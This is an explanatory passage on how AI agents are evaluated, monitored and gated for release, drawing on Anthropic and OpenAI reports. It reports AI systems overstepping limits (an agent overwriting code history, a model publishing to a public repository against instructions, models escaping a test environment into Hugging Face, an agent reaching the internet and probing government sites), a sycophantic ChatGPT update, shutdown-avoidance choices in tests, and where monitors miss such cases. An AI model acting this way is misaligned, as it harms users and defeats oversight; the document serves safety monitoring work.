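A test with no failures can still indicate how close the agent came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, measures this by the chance that a given request produces the bad behaviour. To estimate that chance, the shop could send each of 1,000 fraudulent requests to its agent 100 times. Most might never succeed, while a few might succeed once or twice.

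The method converts each of these chances, p, into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

For the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score of the riskiest request in a much larger set.

The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how likely the model was to comply with the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance. Across all the models and numbers of requests they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest. The forecasts also worked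 for some misaligned choices, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions.

A forecast within a factor of ten can be very useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but it is too rough to support a promise of one failure in a million. Most of the chemical and biological forecasts concerned one exact sentence or keyword, whose probability the researchers could compute directly. When they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 75% of cases they correctly forecast whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones, and both came from the same source. The method hasn't been tested against people who adapt their requests to the model, so it doesn't solve the fraudster problem.

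### Choosing the best of many versions

Suppose the shop writes 16 prompts, each with a true pass rate of 85%, and tests each on its own set of 200 tasks. The highest score will average about 89.5%, purely by luck. Testing all the prompts on the same tasks reduces this advantage from luck but doesn't remove it, and the top-scoring prompt will probably score lower on new tasks.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much picking the best-scoring version inflates its score when small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of tasks. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 tasks not used for selection. With 16 selection tasks, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on the 600 separate tasks.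 With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't reliably produce better final versions. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 tasks never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported improvement, though a single estimate was still off by about six points. The shop should similarly keep some tasks away from its developers and use them only before a release. If the developers revise the prompt whenever it fails those tasks, the tasks become part of the selection set and the shop needs new ones. The kettle task can stay in the regression suite no matter how often the developers have seen it.

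Companies can also pick the best of many scores to show on a public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let some companies test many models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Simulations and a trial with the researchers' own models showed that this selection can raise a company's rating even when its models are no better. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the rule they propose, that every score be published, would also apply to Cohere.

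Checking many results creates false alarms as well as false successes. DoorDash requires no decline across more than 50 evaluations. If each of 50 independent evaluations had a 5% chance of showing a decline by luck, a gate like that would block an unchanged version 92% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons increases, counting every comparison the tester ran.

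### What published results leave out

Miller wrote in 2024 that the usual practice was to print the highest score in bold, often without testing whether the lead was more than noise. Meta's report on Llama 3 did include confidence intervals, but Miller found that some were probably too narrow because they didn't account for some questions being related. Wang criticizes the Terminal-Bench paper for reporting only the variation between runs, which leaves out the error from using a sample of fewer than 100 tasks.

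Safety results are often harder to interpret. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the documents gave enough information to correct for related tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* adds that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't give the number of tests or say how it rounded. That audit looked for documents that reported zero or near-zero results, so it can't show how common these omissions are.

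Even exact counts may not show how often a response is bad, which is the rate that matters to users. In its report on Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 harmful prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and it didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

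## What is monitored once a product is in use?

Once the refund agent has passed its tests and customers start writing to it, the shop relies on reports from customers and staff and on monitors, which are automated checks that run while a product is in use.

Monitors can block an action, alert staff to it, or only record it. For example, a blocking monitor can stop a $600 refund before the money leaves. An alerting monitor lets the refund go through and notifies a member of staff, who may be able to reverse it. A recording monitor adds the refund to a chart that staff review later. Blocking prevents the harm, but the customer has to wait for the check to finish, and any mistake affects a customer immediately. The shop might block payments that break a hard rule, alert staff to refunds that look wrong, and only record curt replies.

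| Source of information | What it reads | What it computes | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service measures | Server logs | Error rate, delay, cost | Alert above a set limit |
| Live LLM judge | A sample of finished conversations | Share that pass a rubric | Record, or alert after a fall |
| Content filter | Every message | Probability that it is harmful | Block, or send to a reviewer |
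| Action check | An agent's tool calls | Whether the rules and the user allow them | Block, or alert afterwards |
| Drift detector | Topics and scores over time | Difference from an earlier period | Alert |
| User feedback | Ratings and complaints | Number of each type | Someone investigates |
| A/B test or gradual release | Results from different groups of users | Difference between versions | Wider release or withdrawal |
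| Usage summary | Groups of similar conversations | Common topics and problems | Record |
| Incident report | One serious failure | Its cause and effects | A fix and a new test |

Companies have no agreed standard for choosing what to monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in 2025. One workshop participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

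### Errors, delays and cost

Service measures are the oldest kind of monitoring. The system logs how long each request took, any error, and how much text the model read and wrote. A program adds these up every minute and might page an engineer when more than 2% of requests fail. The figures are easy to collect and cover every conversation, but they miss mistakes that produce no error, such as an agent giving store credit instead of a card refund.

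Service measures such as delay can improve while the product gets worse. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long periods of reasoning could make the program look frozen. Its evals showed slightly worse results and much less delay. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

Unusual service figures can also indicate a quality problem. The bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning also stopped it from reusing stored computation. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A chart of how often Claude Code reused stored computation might have exposed the bug sooner than complaints about forgetfulness did.

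### Grading live conversations

To measure quality directly, the shop can have a validated LLM judge grade a random sample of each day's conversations without reference answers. Anthropic's guide to evals lists "ground truth" among the strengths of production monitoring and the lack of it among the weaknesses. Both are fair, since live traffic shows what the agent did but not what it should have done.

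Some checks don't need a reference answer. If the agent's last message promises a refund and the refunds table has no new row, something is wrong, whatever the refund policy is. Code can also count customers who write again about the same order within three days. For the other checks, support staff have to label a sample.

Random samples reveal common problems but often miss rare ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. To catch serious harms, companies therefore run a filter on every message. The filter is usually a classifier, a model that returns the probability that a text belongs to some category, such as instructions for making a weapon. The product blocks the message or sends it to a reviewer when the probability passes a threshold.

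A filter that never flags anything may be off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. Anthropic later had a model reread what people had written in those chats, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. That is about nine per million chats, so an absence of flags would not have surprised anyone. A company could guard against this by sending a harmful test message through the live system every hour and raising an alarm if the filter doesn't flag it.

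### Why most flags are false

Suppose a product handles a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which sounds respectable. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. The share of flags that are real is:

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Catching all 100 would raise this only to 1%, because nearly all the flags come from the harmless conversations. The company has to cut false alarms, and it can do so by raising the threshold or by adding a slower, more careful review of whatever the quick filter flags. In the table, the higher threshold catches 70% of harmful conversations and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The careful review keeps 90% of the real flags and 2% of the false ones. (All these rates are invented.)

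| | Quick filter alone | Higher threshold | Quick filter, then careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 90 | 70 | 81 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,999 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 6.5% | 29% |
| Human reading time at 5 minutes a flag | 841 hours | 89 hours | 23 hours |
| Reviewers needed, at 6 hours a day each | 140 | 15 | 4 |

The careful review can use a larger model, since it covers only about 1% of the traffic. But the company has to measure that model's error rates on conversations the quick filter flagged, which are harder to judge than average.

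The right threshold also depends on what a flag triggers. A monitor that blocks conversations usually needs a higher threshold than one that alerts reviewers, because blocking harmless conversations annoys customers, while sending them to reviewers only adds to the cost of review. With few reviewers, a low threshold can do more harm than good, because real cases wait in a queue behind thousands of false ones.

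Nobody sees the harmful conversations that the monitor misses. In the example, the quick filter leaves ten of them among some 990,000 unflagged conversations, and a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 to expect to find one. Companies therefore estimate the catch rate from cases they have planted or collected, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that those cases resemble real ones.

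### Checking what an agent does

An agent's actions are often easier to judge than its words. Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands. Users approved nearly all of these requests, so Anthropic built a classifier to approve or block the commands instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions such as reading files or editing them within the project skip the classifier. For riskier actions, the model first gives a quick one-word verdict that leans towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning about it before deciding.

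The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because these might mislead it. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the quick filter wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But the second look also increased misses. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system let 17% through, compared with 6.6% for the quick filter alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

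In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

With a false-block rate of 0.4% per command, a session of 200 commands has about a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent. A block therefore doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to proceed, and the program hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

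How the classifier compares with a human reviewer depends on how carefully the person reads each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, and allowed six that a tester had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

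The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But the decline over a session is good evidence that people become less attentive when they are asked to approve everything, which is a problem for any governance plan that relies on a person to check each step. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

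### How developers monitor their own agents

AI developers also use agents internally, often before the public can, and monitor them. Some of this monitoring is offline, meaning that a model reads transcripts after the agent has acted and passes suspicious ones to people. These transcripts come from real use, unlike the cases in most offline evaluation. In 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended offline monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents.

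OpenAI's system has more stages than the example above. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read the model's internal activity, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. The probes run on every word or piece of a word that the model produces, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

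Pausing by default is sensible when alarms are rare and serious, but the rule becomes hard to follow if most alarms are false. OpenAI didn't report in its August post how many alarms there were or how many turned out to be real.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring, and that neither had published the most useful number. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged invented transcripts of an agent attempting harm, but not how many of these reached a human, which may be fewer because later filters can discard flags. OpenAI reported that its monitor caught every transcript that employees had flagged independently. This is weak evidence that the monitor works well if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish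 the share of outputs they monitor in each kind of use and the share of planted attacks that reach human review. The second figure would test the whole monitoring process, including the later filters.

### Drift

Some problems show up only as drift, a gradual change across many conversations. A drift detector compares a recent period with an earlier one on measures such as the mix of topics, the length of messages or the judge's pass rate, and raises an alert when the difference is larger than chance would explain.

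The score can fall because the mix of requests has changed, even if the agent hasn't got worse. Suppose the shop's agent handles 95% of ordinary requests correctly and 70% of gift card requests. After Christmas, gift cards go from 5% of conversations to 15%, and the overall pass rate drops from 93.8% to 91.3%, although the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. With 2,000 graded conversations in each period, that drop is about three standard errors, so the detector would raise an alert.

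The shop should therefore compare scores within each topic. If those have fallen too, it can rerun the fixed offline suite to see whether the agent now performs differently on the same inputs. It should also have the judge regrade some old transcripts, because the supplier may have updated the judge's model. If neither check finds a change, customers are probably asking harder questions within the same topics, and the suite needs new tasks. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the unsolved problems of monitoring.

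### Complaints, A/B tests and gradual release

Few users give feedback, and those who do tend to report severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong. If a customer gives a thumbs-down after an agent refuses a refund, the agent may have broken the refund policy, or it may have followed a policy the customer dislikes.

An A/B test avoids some of this by randomly assigning customers to one of two versions and comparing what each group does, for example how many come back with the same problem. Because the assignment is random, a holiday rush or a price rise affects both groups equally. A/B tests are slow, though, and don't explain the differences they find.

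Gradual release is meant only to limit the damage from a faulty version. The company gives a new version to a small "canary" group, perhaps 1% of users, and widens the release if monitoring detects no problems. Some companies add a soak period, a fixed wait so that slow-developing problems, such as the Claude Code bug in idle sessions, have time to appear.

Faults that affect few conversations are hard to detect in either kind of comparison. Suppose 2% of the shop's conversations normally lead to a complaint, and a new version has a fault that affects 0.8% of conversations and causes a complaint in half of those. The complaint rate rises to 2.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the shop needs about 21,000 conversations in each group. Collecting them would take over four months at 10,000 conversations a month, but only about an hour for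 a company with a million a day.

### Three bugs that Anthropic's evals missed

Large companies can still miss a fault for weeks. In early August 2025, some users reported that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that these reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports became more frequent, and found three bugs in the systems that run its models.

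Starting on August 5, a bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers caused many more to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the episode. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

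Another bug began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally made the models choose words that didn't fit the context. A reply to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

The remaining bug affected how the models chose their next word. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one at random from the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable word when the randomness was set to zero, and it added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned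 completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on the debugging tools could change the outcome. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to two other models.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evals, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and a canary release. None of these caught the bugs in time. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still passes the task. The company also acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evals. Even if every request misdirected by the routing bug in early August had failed, the pass rate on a suite of 1,000 tasks would have fallen by about 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of 1.1 points at a pass rate of 85%.

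The complaints were confusing too, because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. Negative reports jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers. To protect users, its privacy rules also limit when engineers can read conversations that users haven't sent in as feedback, and this kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed.

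Afterwards, the company built evals that are better at telling a working system from a broken one and committed to running quality evals continuously on the live systems. It added a check for unexpected characters before each release and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy. A chart of complaints alongside every product change, including routine server changes, would be simpler and might have revealed the routing bug on the day it got worse.

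Something similar happened about half a year later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) covers three overlapping changes: the lower reasoning setting, the lost reasoning and the prompt line that limited the length of replies. Again, the changes affected different users at different times, and the result looked like a vague, general decline. This time the faults were in the product built around the model. Two unrelated experiments at first helped hide the lost reasoning from Anthropic's staff. The company now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have, and it is adding soak periods and gradual release for any change that might make the agent less intelligent.

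In both cases, specific examples from users helped Anthropic find the cause. Anthropic had just invested in more sensitive evals, which are worth having, but it still heard about a decline from its customers first.

### Learning from conversations without reading them all

Privacy limits what monitoring systems can show staff. Support conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes health problems, and some companies have promised business customers not to read theirs. A usage summary is one compromise. A language model writes a short description of each conversation without the personal details, a program groups similar descriptions, and staff see only groups large enough to hide any one person. The shop might learn, without anyone reading the conversations, that 400 customers asked about cracked lids this month.

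Rao and colleagues point to a trade-off between privacy and detail in Clio, Anthropic's tool of this kind. A summary that hides individual users also hides the rare conversation that a safety team most needs to see. Summaries therefore suit questions about what people use a product for, but searching for serious harm requires a monitor that can send a particular conversation to an authorised reviewer.

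### From a flag to a test

Suppose the live judge flags a conversation in which a customer with two kettle orders got a refund on the wrong one. A support worker confirms the mistake and searches for similar cases. Someone then replaces the customer's details with invented ones, rebuilds the two orders in the test database and writes a task with a reference solution. The current agent should fail this task at least some of the time. If it never fails, the task probably lacks whatever caused the mistake. After the agent is fixed, someone adds the task to the regression suite.

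OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evals hadn't captured. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it published them in a public code repository. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evals and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that reads each session as a whole, because a series of steps can have an unacceptable result even when each step looks harmless. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it.

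OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions in the replays. After restoring limited access, OpenAI kept tuning the safeguards to reduce needless interruptions.

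An incident report, which records what happened, who was affected, the cause and the fix, can pass such lessons on to other companies. During the 2025 bugs, Anthropic posted dated updates on its public status page, in a notice titled *Model output quality* (2025), before it published the full explanation. Such sharing is still patchy, even where the law requires some reports. Rao and colleagues found that the term "AI incident" has no clear definition, that each public database uses its own criteria, and that people don't know where to report bad behaviour by a model as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Workshop participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which makes the databases a poor guide to how often less newsworthy failures occur.

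## How do results decide what is released, changed or withdrawn?

The shop's test results go to a release gate, and someone should have written the gate's rule before the results arrived. A team that has already seen a score of 97.4% can easily find reasons to set the threshold at 97%. Writing the rule early also makes someone decide what will happen if the score is bad, which the team that measured groundedness never did.

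The shop could keep the rule and the decision in one record (all the details are invented):

| Item | Entry for the new version |
|---|---|
| Criteria, fixed two weeks before the tests | At least 98% of 200 refund tasks correct; no payment to a stranger in 300 attempted frauds; no other group of tasks worse than in the current version |
| Results | 197 of 200 correct; no payments to strangers; Spanish tasks down from 18 of 20 to 14 of 20 |
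| Owner of the decision | Head of customer service |
| Exception | Release despite the Spanish result; staff answer all Spanish messages for 30 days while a developer fixes the prompt |
| Limited release | 20% of customers for two weeks |
| Rollback | Return to the old version after any refund to a stranger, or if more than 12% of customers write again about the same order (normally 8%) |

The exception needs an end date. Without one, the shop has lowered its standard for Spanish speakers without anyone deciding to. With only 20 tasks, a drop of four could be luck, but the shop should run more trials to find out rather than remove the criterion.

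The head of customer service is a sensible owner because her staff will deal with the consequences, while the developer who wrote the new prompt wants to see it used. At 10,000 conversations a month, the limited release covers about 900, which is enough to notice repeat contacts rising from 8% to 12% but far too few to detect a subtle fault.

Whoever is on duty should be able to roll back without asking the owner, because an unnecessary return to a version that has worked for months usually does less harm than leaving a faulty one running. The shop has to keep the older version ready to run, though, and a rollback doesn't recover refunds that the agent has already paid out.

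### Thresholds, comparisons and judgement

A fixed threshold such as 98% is easy to explain and to check afterwards, but it treats a noisy score as exact. A version that truly gets 97% of refunds right has about a 28% chance of reaching 98% on 200 tasks, and one that truly gets 98.5% right has about an 18% chance of falling short. A threshold also counts all failures equally, so three clumsy refusals weigh the same as three refunds to the wrong card.

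Comparing a new version with the current one catches regressions without requiring anyone to agree on what "good enough" means. But if the current version is bad, an equally bad new one will pass. Losses too small for the suite to detect can also add up. If the gate allows drops of less than one point, ten releases could lower the score by nearly ten points without failing a comparison. The shop can guard against this by also comparing each new version with one from a year ago. Neither comparison works for a new ability, such as cancelling subscriptions, because the earlier versions didn't have it.

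Judgement means that people read the scores, the transcripts and the testers' notes, and then decide. Of these methods, only judgement can take account of a fault nobody wrote a test for. But the decision depends on who makes it, deadline pressure can easily change it, and outsiders have little they can check.

Most serious release processes mix these methods. The hard cases are those in which they disagree, as they did at OpenAI in April 2025.

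### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", but was delighted with the longer explanation the company published on May 2 and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

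That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), begins by describing how the model is trained. OpenAI gives the model prompts, rates its answers with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

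The update then went through the usual review:

- Offline evals covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
- Safety evals could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to cause direct harm. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Evals for hallucination and deception existed mainly to track progress.
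- In a small A/B test, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that it "felt" slightly off.

No eval in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy as a problem either. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

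OpenAI had good numbers for the update but also a vague unease about it, and released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," but did not say who had made the decision.

The release reached all users on Friday, and OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

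### Should the testers have won?

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the test's measures included the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice has improved. Testing ten times as many users would only have measured approval more precisely. The testers gave vague impressions, but they were judging something other than user approval.

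This one case doesn't show that testers' hunches should outrank metrics, and people know about it because the release went wrong. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happens with most updates, unease can't be a reason to block one.

It can still be a reason to delay a release. The testers could have spent a few days comparing how the old and new versions responded to a user who announces a rash plan to quit a job. If the new version praised every such plan, the team would have had an example to discuss and a starting point for an eval. If the testers had found nothing, the only consequence would have been a delay of a few days.

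OpenAI promised a stricter release process, in which problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch based on rough measurements or qualitative signals, even if the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy evals to the process and planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some versions early and comment directly. It said it would describe the known limitations of every update. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

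### When a high score is bad news

A high score on a test of hacking means that a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, could do more damage, whereas the shop always welcomes a higher score. Several developers of frontier models have therefore published safety frameworks, which set out in advance what safeguards a dangerous capability requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, lists elements that the frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, timetables for evals, and oversight from inside and outside the company. Developers also state that they will try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, because a test that misses some of them makes the model look safer than it is.

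The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees the decisions.

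In August 2026, OpenAI judged under the framework that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI says it also required its strictest security for any work on Astra, and that many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to environments that met the new standard.

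After more evals, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. With the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched it anyway, with stronger safeguards. Under this framework, a dangerous score changes what the company has to do before a release but doesn't rule the release out.

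Acting in August on suspicion alone was sensible. A false alarm leads to delay and extra safeguards, while a missed threshold could mean giving anyone with an account a dangerous tool. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg in December 2025 that OpenAI was already planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. But the more often a company acts on suspicion, the less its decisions depend on evals. Evals can show that a model needs stronger safeguards, but people still have to decide when the risk is "sufficiently" small.

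OpenAI's August pause is nonetheless the clearest recent example of a capability assessment stopping work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause once a model reached Critical. An incident in July also played some part. OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the break-in, though it had underscored the urgency.

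### What the public record contains

When OpenAI releases a frontier model, it publishes a system card, a document with the results of the model's capability and safety evals. A risk report is a company's wider analysis of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic published a partly redacted one in August 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), cites it as part of the company's effort to inform the public.

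These documents omit more than the counts that Kaur found missing. In 2025, OpenAI wrote system cards for "big new launches", while its release notes for the sycophantic update gave too little detail about what had changed. To check a release decision rather than a model, an outsider would also need to know which criteria the company had set beforehand, which ones the model missed and who accepted the shortfall, all of which are in the shop's one-page record.

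### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a web-search training task reached the live internet, which it was not supposed to be able to do, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the run took about another two and a half hours.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI first stopped that training run and later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It planned to keep the pause in place until it had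 confirmed the repair and had people deliberately attack the system to find other gaps. The pause ended on October 1.

The pause therefore began with an incident, and OpenAI used its judgement to extend it from one run to all of them. Tests were a condition for ending it. Outside pressure may also have mattered. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a standard that only OpenAI could apply.

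The Hugging Face break-in happened during an eval, so there was reason to pause evaluation, even though evals are how a company finds out whether a model is safe. If a model can do harm while somebody is testing it, a check just before public release comes too late.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore describes safeguards for three stages and a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. This table draws on a detailed account from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers intend.

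| Stage | How people use the model | Evidence before this stage | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in a closed environment | | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour; replays of recorded coding sessions | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
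| Public release | Use by customers everywhere | Further alignment and safety evals; automated attacks; a review of alerts from staff use; outside testing for the most capable models | Alignment, filters and later investigation |

Treating staff use as a release in its own right is probably the most useful part of this, because employees' work is more varied than any test suite, as OpenAI had learned from its long-running model in July. The drawback is that new failures first affect the company's staff and anyone else the model can reach from their computers.

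Later in September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised concerns about it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. Jain didn't say which test it had failed, if any. OpenAI had failed to make roughly the same decision in April 2025, when it went ahead with a release despite its testers' unease.

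### Anthropic's held releases

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay was mainly to give the company time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

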